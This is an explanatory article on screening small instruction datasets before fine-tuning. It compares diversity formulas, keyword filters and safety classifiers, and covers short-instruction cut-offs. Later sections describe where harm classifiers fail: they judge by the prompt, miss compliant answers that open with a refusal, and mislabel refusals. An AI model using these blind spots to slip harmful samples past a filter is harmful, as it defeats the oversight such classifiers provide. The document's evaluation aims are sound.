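# Screening Small Instruction Datasets Before Fine-Tuning: Diversity Scores, Harmful-Sample Flags and Short-Instruction Checks

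## Instruction datasets and the three checks made before fine-tuning

An instruction dataset is a collection of written requests, each paired with the response a language model should give. Developers use these pairs to fine-tune a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, training it further so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. Some instruction datasets have millions of pairs, but many have between a few hundred and about ten thousand. Before training on a small dataset, teams often run three quick checks: a score for how varied the pairs are, a count of pairs that look harmful, and a count of instructions that look too short. Measuring or removing samples before fine-tuning is called screening. When people call it "pre-training" screening, they mean that it happens before fine-tuning, not before the earlier stage in which the model learned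 from web-scale text.

A sample is one instruction-response pair, plus any extra text it needs. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to choose fine-tuning data, divides the usual sample into an instruction, an input and a response. The instruction might be "Rewrite this sentence in plain English", the input "The committee has resolved to defer its determination", and the response "The committee will decide later." Many samples have no input. In *Self-Instruct*, a paper on getting a model to generate its own training samples, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out that the line between instruction and input is loose. A request for an essay on school safety can go entirely in the instruction, or the instruction can ask for an essay on "the following topic" and leave the topic to the input. This choice affects any check that counts words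 in only one of the two fields.

During fine-tuning, software joins the instruction and the input into a prompt and cuts the whole sample into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to each token of the response, given everything that comes before it. The loss for sample *i*, in the form that Qin and colleagues give, is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{j=t}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j};\, \theta)$$

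Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the sample's tokens, $t$ is the position where the response begins, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to reduce the total loss over all samples. Each sample's loss is summed only over the response tokens, so the model learns to produce the responses and uses the instructions only as context. A sample that pairs a vicious request with a polite refusal therefore trains the model to refuse.

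### How small datasets became common

Two results in 2023 led people to take small instruction datasets seriously. In March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a model made at Stanford by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 machine-generated samples. The work cost less than $600, and in the team's preliminary evaluation the model behaved much like a commercial model from OpenAI.

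Two months later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, cut the number to 1,000. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 story prompts with replies from Reddit, wrote 200 samples themselves, and added 50 from an existing academic collection. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these samples. Crowd workers who compared models' answers to 300 test prompts tended to prefer LIMA's to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 samples, and in 43% of cases they rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, which they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, was that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first stage of training and fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people, in which case a small set should be enough.

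The comparison favored LIMA more than the headline suggests. Some of the paper's authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, others wrote 200 of the training samples, and the two groups had significant contact beforehand, according to a footnote. Still, the lesson that *less is more* has become proverbial, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, likens it to a student who learns more from a few good examples in office hours than from days with poor materials.

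The paper's side experiments are the more important part for screening. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange samples gave clearly better answers than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtered Stack Exchange samples beat unfiltered ones by half a point. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to sixteenfold brought no visible gain. If these results hold, they are a reason to measure variety and quality before training and to worry less about size. They are weaker support for any particular measurement, because Zhou and colleagues varied diversity by switching websites rather than by calculating a score, and they acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways that affect the result.

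### Three questions, and two kinds of property

Each of the three checks seems easy to interpret. A diversity score is a single number for how much the samples differ from one another, and it is supposed to show whether the set is varied. A classifier (a model or a rule that labels text under a written policy) flags each sample that crosses its threshold, and the number of flags is supposed to show whether the set is free of harmful content. The count of short instructions, usually those below some number of words, is supposed to show whether the requests have any substance.

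A reviewer can judge whether a sample is harmful or short by looking at that sample alone, and the total for a dataset is the number of samples flagged. Diversity, however, is a property of the whole set. If a team merges two identical sets of 500 samples, the number of flags doubles, but the merged set is no more varied than either original.

Xie gives a more extreme case in *What is data quality?*. Suppose the document with the highest quality score on the web exists in a million copies. Selecting the million best documents would then return only copies of that document. Removing duplicates would fix this case, as Xie says, but the general problem remains because scoring examples one at a time cannot measure the composition of the whole collection.

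Software documentation sometimes confuses the two. OpenDCAI's *InstagFilter* (2025) describes a filter that uses a model to tag each instruction by topic and treats a higher tag count as greater "content diversity". An instruction with many tags may well be rich, but the filter would also pass a thousand copies of it.

Even a single sample can be hard to classify, because its instruction may be harmful while its response is not. The LIMA training set contains 13 prompts that Zhou and colleagues describe as toxic or malevolent to some degree, each with a carefully written response that refuses in part or in full and explains why. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The test did not include a model trained without the 13 samples, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the 80%. But a team that deleted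 every sample with a toxic or malevolent instruction would delete these 13, the only samples that Zhou and colleagues included for safety.

Instruction length has the same limitation, because a short request can have a substantial answer. The wikiHow prompts in LIMA average 12 tokens, and their responses average 1,811.

### The filters of Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Earlier versions of the diversity check and the length check appeared in the software that produced the first machine-generated instruction datasets. Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by hand. At each step they prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, with eight instructions from the growing pool, six human-written and two machine-generated, and had it produce new ones. A model prompted in this way repeats itself and sometimes produces junk, so they filtered its output before adding it to the pool.

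The variety filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of each text. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions and falls between 0 and 1. For example, "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" each have seven words and share six in order, so they score 6/7, or 0.86. Wang and colleagues added a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool, so if the first of these were in the pool, the second would be rejected. "Compose a few verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first but would pass, because the two share only "a" and "the" and score 0.29. Since the rule only limits repeated wording, a pool of a thousand recipe requests could satisfy it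 if each were phrased differently enough.

Wang and colleagues say only that they removed instructions that were "too long or too short". The exact limits appear in the program that the Stanford group released with Alpaca. That program builds on the Self-Instruct pipeline and produced the 52,000 samples for less than $500, according to tatsu-lab's *stanford alpaca*, the project's description of its code. In the program, tatsu-lab's *generate instruction*, an instruction fails if it has three words or fewer, or more than 150. The count covers only the instruction field, so two samples that would teach the model the same thing can get different results. "Translate to French", with the sentence to translate in the input field, has three words and fails, while "Translate to French: The train leaves at noon" has eight and passes.

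Later developers copied the scheme and changed some of the numbers. *SeRL* (2025), a method for training a model on instructions that it generates itself, takes the 0.7 limit from earlier work. It drops instructions of fewer than three words because they lack the context needed to solve a problem, and those over 150 words because they often contain redundant text or even the solution. The *camel.datagen.self_instruct.filter* package from CAMEL-AI, a project that publishes open-source tools for generating data, has default limits of 5 and 200 words.

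| Source | Limit on ROUGE-L overlap | Shortest instruction kept | Longest instruction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct paper | below 0.7 | not stated | not stated |
| Alpaca code | 0.7 | 4 words | 150 words |
| SeRL | 0.7 | 3 words | 150 words |
| CAMEL-AI defaults | 0.7 | 5 words | 200 words |

The four-word instruction "Summarize the following article" is too short under CAMEL-AI's defaults but long enough under the other two sets of limits, so a figure for "too short" means little unless the team also states the cut-off. The reasons given for SeRL's limits make sense for mathematical problems, where a two-word question can hardly be complete, but they apply less well to a general assistant, which has to handle very short requests.

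Alpaca's program rejects any instruction that contains one of 18 entries on a keyword list, among them "image", "graph", "file", "map", "draw", "video", "music" and "go to". The list is meant to remove tasks that language models can't do, but it is easily mistaken for a safety filter. A comment in the program describes the words as "not suitable for language models", and Wang and colleagues likewise say that they excluded words for things that language models usually could not process. The prompt that asked for new tasks, which survives in a copy titled *alpaca instruction gen*, rules out visual and audio output for the same reason. The program therefore rejects "Summarize the plot of Hamlet" because it contains "plot", while "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour" passes every word rule.

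The Alpaca code has no equivalent of the harm count, and at least one descendant also lacks one. The default filters in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.datagen.self_instruct.self_instruct* check for length, keywords, opening punctuation, non-English openings and overlap, but not for harmful content. Taori and colleagues later took down Alpaca's public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

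In the Self-Instruct paper, one author examined 200 samples that had passed filters like these. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the response was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and all the fields were valid in 54%. These estimates are rough because they come from one annotator and 200 samples, but they are still enough to show that the filters are not a reliable test of correctness. Qin and colleagues note that hand-crafted indicators of this type can remove unreadable or incoherent text but cannot detect a response that does not match its instruction.

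Fine-tuning on the filtered samples still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks it had not seen in training. Here, ROUGE-L compares the model's answer with a reference answer. A dataset with faults in almost half its samples can still be very useful to a model that starts out barely able to follow instructions.

### One screening report and its two uses

Suppose a team has 1,000 samples for fine-tuning a general assistant. Screening gives the dataset a diversity score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, flags 14 samples as harmful, and flags 38 for having instructions that are too short. Some samples may have both flags, so between 38 and 52 samples have at least one. The team can't interpret the diversity score without knowing which formula produced it and how other datasets score on the same formula.

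The team might use this report to predict how useful a dataset will be, when deciding whether it is worth a training run or which of two sets to buy. They might also use it to vouch for safety, by telling a manager or a customer that the tuned model will be no more likely than the starting model to help with harmful requests. These two uses need separate evidence, even though both rely on the same four figures.

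Usefulness depends mostly on averages. Xie argues that data quality depends on the tasks people want the model for, and that the direct way to measure it, training a model on the dataset and testing that model, is expensive. A diversity score is a cheaper substitute. Trusting it would require evidence from many datasets that better scores fairly consistently go with better trained models. The Self-Instruct result suggests that a few bad samples would do little to weaken that relation.

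A handful of harmful samples can undermine a safety claim, including samples the classifier missed. LIMA offers a hint, from a harmless setting, of how much a few samples can change a model. Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to their 1,000 samples and trained again. Over ten test conversations, the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test was small, and it measured conversational skill rather than willingness to help with a crime. But the added samples made up less than 3% of the set, so it is hard to dismiss 14 flagged samples because they are only 1.4%. Supporting a safety claim requires testing both the starting model and the tuned model on harmful requests, and counting the harmful samples that were not flagged.

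Researchers have studied these questions by analysing the definitions of scores to see what they could measure in principle, testing classifiers against human-labelled samples to see how often they are wrong, and correlating datasets' scores with the performance of models trained on them. Controlled training runs, which change one feature of a dataset and hold the rest fixed, come closest to showing cause. The published practices of dataset builders and fine-tuning services show how much weight they give the checks.

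## What diversity scores calculate

The hypothetical team's diversity score of 0.62 could have come from any of dozens of formulas. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 measures that work on embeddings alone. The same group's software package, *emb-diversity* (2026), includes 22 because the field has no single agreed measure. Even a measure's name doesn't always identify its formula, since "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

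Most of the formulas count words, measure distances between samples, or check how well the dataset covers a larger collection. NovelSum, a newer score made for instruction datasets, combines distances with information about the larger collection.

### Counting words

The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words. "The more the merrier" has three distinct words out of four and scores 0.75. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, calculate the ratio for each sample $x_i$ and average it over the $N$ samples of the dataset:

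$$\text{TTR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{distinct tokens in } x_i}{\text{all tokens in } x_i}$$

This average describes the vocabulary within each sample and does not compare samples with each other. When Yang and colleagues filled a dataset with 10,000 copies of one sample, its ratio was 0.887, slightly better than the 0.870 for 10,000 samples they picked at random from a large pool.

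Distinct n-gram scores work on the dataset as a whole. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the score divides the number of different n-grams by the number of all n-grams. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one and add up the ratios for runs of one to four words, so their version has a maximum of 4:

$$\text{NGD} = \sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams in the dataset}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the dataset}}$$

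A copied sample increases the denominator of each fraction but adds almost nothing to the numerator, so the score correctly falls. But Friedman and Dieng (2022) note in *The Vendi Score* that one sentence much longer than the rest can inflate n-gram diversity even when the rest are very similar.

Self-BLEU compares texts in pairs. BLEU is a measure from machine translation that gives the overlap in n-grams between a text and a reference text, and Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the dataset as references:

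$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{BLEU}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here a high value means repetition, so a lower score is better.

All of these scores depend on wording, so, like Self-Instruct's overlap limit, they treat a paraphrase as something new.

### Measuring distances between samples

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when they are treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

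The most popular score of this type is the mean distance $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of samples:

$$\text{mean distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Nearest-neighbour distance looks only at the closest other sample to each one:

$$\text{nearest-neighbour distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i} d_{ij}$$

Suppose a dataset has four samples: a bread recipe, an exact copy of that recipe, a question about tax law, and a request to debug a program. For simplicity, let the distance be 0 between the two copies and 1 between samples on different topics. Five of the six pairs then have distance 1, so the mean distance is 5/6, or about 0.83. Each copy is at distance 0 from its nearest neighbour and each of the other two samples is at distance 1, so the mean nearest-neighbour distance is 0.5.

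The Vendi score answers a more intuitive question, namely how many completely different samples would be as diverse as this set. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where researchers turn the proportions of species in a population into an "effective number" of species. They put the similarities of all pairs into an $n \times n$ table $K$, divide it by $n$ and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$. These numbers add up to 1, and they play the part of the species' proportions. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly they divide the total:

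$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

In the example, the recipe and its copy count as one species with half the population, and the other two samples have a quarter each. The eigenvalues are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or about 1.04, and the score is its exponential, about 2.83. This is below 3, the number of different samples, because the recipe has twice the weight of each of the others.

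The mean distance and the Vendi score can disagree. Friedman and Dieng compared sets of 2,500 molecules from several generating programs, one of which had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. That program's output had one of the highest mean distances, 0.871, but the lowest Vendi score in the comparison, 251, against 404 for the original molecules. A few clusters of copies barely change the mean distance, because most pairs still consist of unlike molecules.

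*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores that differ in a setting called the order, which changes the relative weight of rare and common types. The four samples score 2.91 at order 0.5, 2.83 at order 1 (the original) and 2.67 at order 2. Yang and colleagues use order 0.5, and their published values for sets of 10,000 samples run into the millions, although a standard Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples. Dividing their values by 10,000 gives plausible figures, about 1.1 for a set made of one repeated sample and 7.2 for a set made of ten, so their calculation may include an extra factor of *n*, the number of samples. Either way, their values are not comparable with Vendi scores from other software.

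### Covering a larger pool

Coverage scores measure a dataset against a larger pool, usually the collection from which a team selected it. For cluster entropy, software first sorts the pool into $K$ groups of similar samples. If $p_k$ is the share of the dataset's samples that fall into group $k$, the score is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

$H$ is highest when the dataset is spread evenly over all the groups. Raising 2 to the power of $H$ gives an effective number of groups. With 1,000 groups, a random selection from Yang and colleagues' pool scored 9.80, or about 890 effective groups. A selection from Dolly, a dataset written by a company's employees, scored 7.83, or about 230. Dolly was not part of the pool, so its low score partly reflects how much it differs from the pool's three sources.

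Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each sample in the pool $P$ is a customer, and each sample in the dataset $X$ is a warehouse. In the standard form, with $s$ for similarity, the score is

$$\text{FL}(X) = \sum_{j \in P}\max_{i \in X} s(x_i, x_j)$$

A high value means that most of the pool has a close match in the dataset. Yang and colleagues print a different formula, which adds up the *distance* from each pool sample to its closest match. That sum falls as coverage improves, yet their results table treats higher values as better. The table almost certainly reports sums of similarities instead. In it, a single sample copied 10,000 times scores 125,000, and 10,000 random samples score 299,000. Divided by the pool size of about 396,000, these totals give average similarities of 0.32 and 0.76. If they were sums of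 distances, one sample would cover the pool better than 10,000 different ones. Anyone who implements the printed formula and picks the highest score will choose the dataset with the worst coverage.

Both scores depend on what the pool contains. If 60% of the pool is programming questions, a dataset needs many programming questions to score well. Including a topic that is missing from the pool doesn't raise a dataset's facility location score unless the topic resembles something in the pool.

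### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to correct two faults they saw in the older formulas. In a plain sum of distances, the many distant samples outweigh the few close ones, which show whether a sample is redundant. Plain distances also understate the differences between samples in fields such as mathematics and programming, where samples with similar embeddings can still teach different things. NovelSum therefore gives each sample a "novelty" score.

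$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\; d(x_i, x_j)$$

and adds up the novelties of all the samples.

The first term, the proximity weight, depends on $\pi_i(j)$, the rank of sample $j$ among the neighbours of sample $i$. With $\alpha = 1$, the nearest neighbour has weight 1, the second nearest 1/2, and the hundredth 1/100. The second term, the density factor, is the inverse of the total distance from $x_j$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is large where the pool is crowded and increases distances there. With the default $\beta = 0.5$, a sample whose neighbours are four times closer has twice the density factor.

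In the four-sample example, with the density factor set to 1, the recipe's nearest neighbour is its copy at distance 0, and the other two samples rank second and third at distance 1. The recipe's novelty is therefore 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6, and the copy's is the same. The tax question and the programming request each have three neighbours at distance 1, so each has a novelty of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 11/6. The total is 5.33, compared with 7.33 for four unrelated samples. The duplicate lowers the score by 27% from its maximum, compared with 17% under the mean distance.

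Yang and colleagues checked the NovelSum formula on 150 points in a plane, selecting 20 of them in three ways. One selection was clumped, one was spread out, and one was spread out but took account of where the points were dense. NovelSum ranked them in that order, from least to most diverse. But Yang and colleagues had chosen this order as the correct one in advance, using the same principles they built into the formula, so the test shows only that the formula does what they intended. Their claim that NovelSum tracks the performance of tuned models more closely than older scores do rests on separate experiments.

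### Replacing the duplicate with a harmful request

Suppose we replace the copied recipe with a request for help stalking a former partner, paired with a response that gives the help. This topic is unrelated to bread, tax and programming, so all six pairs now have distance 1, and the mean distance is 1. The four eigenvalues are each 1/4, which gives the maximum Vendi score of 4. The other scores also rise.

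| Score | With the duplicate | With the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.83 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 2.83 | 4 |
| Cluster entropy, one group per topic | 1.5 | 2 |
| Facility location, pool with one sample per topic | 3 | 4 |
| NovelSum, density factor 1 | 5.33 | 7.33 |

The scores improve because the harmful sample is unlike the rest. A request for gardening advice would have raised them by the same amount, because the formulas do not distinguish harmful differences from useful ones. Deleting the harmful sample would lower the Vendi score from 4 to 3 and leave the mean distance at 1. A team that screens for both harm and diversity can therefore see its diversity score drop because it made the dataset safer.

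Some harmful samples lie close to harmless ones, as a request for a poison may lie close to ordinary chemistry questions, and adding or removing them barely changes the score. Others are outliers, and NovelSum's density factor does little to stop these from raising the score. When NovelSum compares two samples to calculate the novelty of one, it weights the distance by the density around the other. Low density around an isolated sample therefore reduces what it adds to its neighbours' novelty, but not its own novelty.

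Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score and that users should therefore pair the score with a measure of quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds a quality score for each item into the formula. For instruction data, somebody would still have to supply quality scores that take harm into account.

### Copies and near-copies

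The formulas respond differently to repetition, as Yang and colleagues show with datasets they filled with copies. Each dataset has 10,000 samples, but the number of distinct samples varies. The embeddings come from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B model.

| Distinct samples | Type-token ratio | Mean distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Cluster entropy | NovelSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
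| 10 | 0.863 | 0.589 | 0 | 3.27 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 0.866 | 0.634 | 0.001 | 6.50 | 0.461 |
| 1,000 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.001 | 9.06 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 0.871 | 0.634 | 0.001 | 9.72 | 0.656 |
| Random selection, no added copies | 0.870 | 0.634 | 0.606 | 9.80 | 0.675 |

One hundred samples copied 100 times each have almost the same mean distance as a random selection. Each sample has 99 copies among the 9,999 others, so only 1% of pairs have distance 0, and this lowers the mean by less than the ordinary variation between datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, falls to 0 as soon as every sample has one copy, so it can't distinguish 5,000 distinct samples from 50. Of the scores in the table, only cluster entropy and NovelSum rise steadily with the number of distinct samples.

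Near-copies are harder to deal with than exact ones. Suppose someone changes a few words of the duplicated recipe, so that its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0.9. The Vendi score of the four-sample set then rises from 2.83 to 3.12, although the set covers no new topic. Machine-generated datasets often contain many samples built on one template, and small changes to names and numbers could raise their scores in the same way.

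### What else moves a score

Some diversity scores change with dataset size even when variety stays the same. Merging the two identical sets of 500 samples from the earlier example quadruples the sum of pairwise distances, lowers the mean distance by 0.1%, and reduces the nearest-neighbour distance to zero. The Vendi score and the cluster entropy do not change. Su and colleagues warn that several measures in their catalogue are sums that grow with the number of samples, so their values are not comparable between datasets of different sizes.

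Adding samples from the same source also changes the scores. A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples, $n$, and Friedman and Dieng show that scores from small sets tend to underestimate the diversity of their source, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A set of 5,000 will therefore usually have a higher Vendi score than a set of 500 from the same source. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall as samples are added, because each sample has more potential neighbours. If the embedding model produces lists of 384 numbers, a Vendi score based on cosine similarity also cannot exceed 384, however many samples the dataset has.

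Text length is the main problem for word-based scores. Shaib and colleagues scored 500 news articles in full, then scored only the first three sentences of each. The full articles were about six times as long and had an n-gram diversity of 2.64, compared with 3.04 for the opening sentences. Long texts repeat common words and phrases, which lowers the score. Self-BLEU depended much less on length. Shaib and colleagues conclude that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and they suggest cutting all texts to the same length as a crude remedy.

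Length affects embedding-based scores too. Yang and colleagues noticed that short samples were often of low quality and tended to be outliers among the embeddings. To keep these from distorting the results, they removed every sample under 256 tokens. Together with a filter that removed non-English text, this cut their pool from about 506,000 samples to 396,000. They give no figures for the outliers, so this is only weak evidence that short samples affect the scores. But outliers raise a mean distance, so a dataset of short requests could look more diverse simply because it has more short samples. Their findings about the formulas also come from data without such samples.

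The choice of embedding model can even reverse a ranking. With embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B, a selection from Alpaca had a mean distance of 0.605 and one from WizardLM, another machine-generated dataset, had 0.578. With embeddings from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.189 and 0.211, so the WizardLM selection scored as more diverse. An embedding model may also represent the wrong property. When Su and colleagues used one that captures writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic.

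The score also depends on which text a team embeds. A set of 500 different harmful requests, each with the same one-line refusal, is varied if the team embeds the instructions but has no variety if it embeds the responses. If the team embeds the whole sample, the longer field usually has more influence, because a common method, which Yang and colleagues also use, averages the lists of numbers for the individual tokens. In LIMA's wikiHow samples, which have short prompts and long responses, the instruction's tokens would make up less than 1% of that average. Yang and colleagues also cut each sample to 256 tokens before embedding it, which reduces the imbalance but means that two long samples that differ only near the end get identical embeddings.

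### Which comparisons are valid

A team can compare the diversity scores of two datasets fairly if both have the same number of samples and the team embeds the same field of each with the same model, cut to the same length. It must also use the same formula and settings and, for coverage scores and NovelSum, the same pool. If one dataset is larger, the team can average the scores of several random subsets of it, each the size of the smaller dataset. Similarly, a team that has deleted 52 flagged samples can compare the result with versions from which it deleted 52 samples at random.

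Diversity measures can rank datasets in the wrong order even when the comparison is fair. Su and colleagues tested this on datasets of 10,000 items each, varying one property at a time in five steps: the number of topics (variety), how evenly the items were spread over the topics (balance), or how far apart the topics were (disparity). They then scored how well each measure's ranking of the five datasets matched the correct order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. On sentences from Wikipedia, nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.82 over the three properties and the Vendi score averaged 0.77. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each sample's distances to all the others are distributed, did best at 0.88.

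Mean distance did much worse. Its average correlation was about half what it had been on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its performance also depended on the embedding model. It was poor at detecting both variety and balance with one model, reasonable at both with another, and good only at balance with a third. No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so a team cannot tell from a higher score whether its dataset has more topics or only a more even mix of them. The test used single Wikipedia sentences, which are much shorter and more uniform than instruction samples, so the exact ranking of measures may not hold for instruction data.

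These results don't support a universal pass mark. Suppose the pass mark were a mean distance of 0.5. With LLaMA-3-8B's embeddings, every dataset that Yang and colleagues tested would pass except the one that repeated a single sample, so even ten samples copied 1,000 times each would pass. With Qwen-2.5-7B's embeddings, every dataset would fail, including those chosen for diversity, because the highest value was 0.440. The right level also depends on the purpose, since a dataset for a tax assistant ought to be less varied than one for a general assistant. If the hypothetical team's 0.62 is a mean distance on LLaMA-3-8B's embeddings, it lies between the values for the ten copied samples (0.589) and a random selection (0.634).

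## How harmful samples are flagged and how many are missed

The hypothetical team's report counts 14 of its 1,000 samples as harmful. The harm classifier behind that count can miss a harmful sample, and it can flag a harmless one. To find out how often each happens, researchers run the classifier on texts that people have already labelled and compare the answers:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful samples flagged}}{\text{all harmful samples}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful samples flagged}}{\text{all samples flagged}}$$

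Recall is the share of harmful samples that the classifier flags, so if recall is 74%, 26% of the harmful samples stay in the dataset. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. Many papers report only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A classifier with 90% recall and 70% precision has the same F1 score (79%) as one with 70% recall and 90% precision, but the second misses three times as many harmful samples.

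### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest classifier is a keyword list, which works like Alpaca's word filter but with words that suggest harm. It is fast, and anyone can see why a sample was flagged. But it can flag harmless samples, because "coke" can mean a drink and "shoot" can mean "photograph". Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found that words like these set off false alarms even in their trained classifier. A list also misses harm expressed in ordinary words. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur.

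Developers build a trained classifier by writing a policy, collecting texts labelled under it, and fine-tuning a language model to reproduce the labels. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are examples. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that takes a safety policy and a conversation as input and outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category. The policy has eight harm categories for both instructions and responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright violation. A ninth category, for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, applies only to instructions. To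 keep the classifier from relying on wording, the team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

A team can also skip the labelled examples and give a policy to a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a variation on this method, trained further to apply whatever policy the user supplies. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that sends the policy as the system message. The model then writes out its reasoning about the text and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The team can change the policy by editing a document instead of training a new classifier.

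OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform the prompted model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the prompted model when the subject is nuanced, labelled samples are scarce and good explanations matter more than speed. These conditions fit the screening of 1,000 samples fairly well.

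Prompted models also misread policies. In a manual review of 80 wrong verdicts, *GSPR* (2025), a paper on a classifier that reasons from a policy, attributed 20 to misinterpretation of the policy and 17 to excessive caution. Accuracy is much lower when a model has to apply several policies correctly at once. In an internal test, OpenAI counted a text as correct only if the model's labels were right under every policy supplied, and the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and 43.6%. A team should probably trust its flag counts for individual categories less than the total.

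### Judging the instruction, the response or the pair

A sample has two sides, and the verdict can depend on which one the classifier judges.

| Instruction | Response | Flag if the tool judges the instruction? | Flag if it judges the response in context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Yes | No |
| Harmful | Gives the help | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless | Contains harmful advice | No | Yes |
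| Harmless | Harmless | No | No |

For fine-tuning data, the sensible choice is to judge the response with the instruction as context. A team that judges only instructions will throw away useful refusals, such as the 13 in LIMA, and keep harmful advice given in answer to an innocent question. Judging only responses isn't enough either because, as Lenin and colleagues point out, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. *CourtGuard* (2026) considers both, labeling a pair unsafe if the prompt is harmful and the response complies.

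A classifier that receives both the prompt and the response may still judge mostly by the prompt. Lenin and colleagues built pairs of samples with the same prompt, one with a safe response and one with an unsafe response. Their first model, trained on 478,532 responses, classified only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. Nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well by judging the prompt and largely ignoring the response. Training on matched pairs fixed much of the problem, but a team cannot tell from a classifier's description whether its developers did the same. A team can test for the fault by giving the classifier a few harmful requests, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer.

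Some classifiers detect refusals separately, so a team could flag harmful instructions and then clear the samples whose responses are refusals. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark of prompts and responses, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 98.4% of refusals with a precision of 83.3%. About one in six of the responses it labeled as refusals were not refusals, so automatic clearing could return harmful samples to the dataset. An obvious risk is a response that opens with a refusal and then provides the harmful content anyway.

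### Thresholds

Most trained classifiers calculate a probability that a text is harmful and flag the text if the probability reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the classifier to miss more harmful texts.

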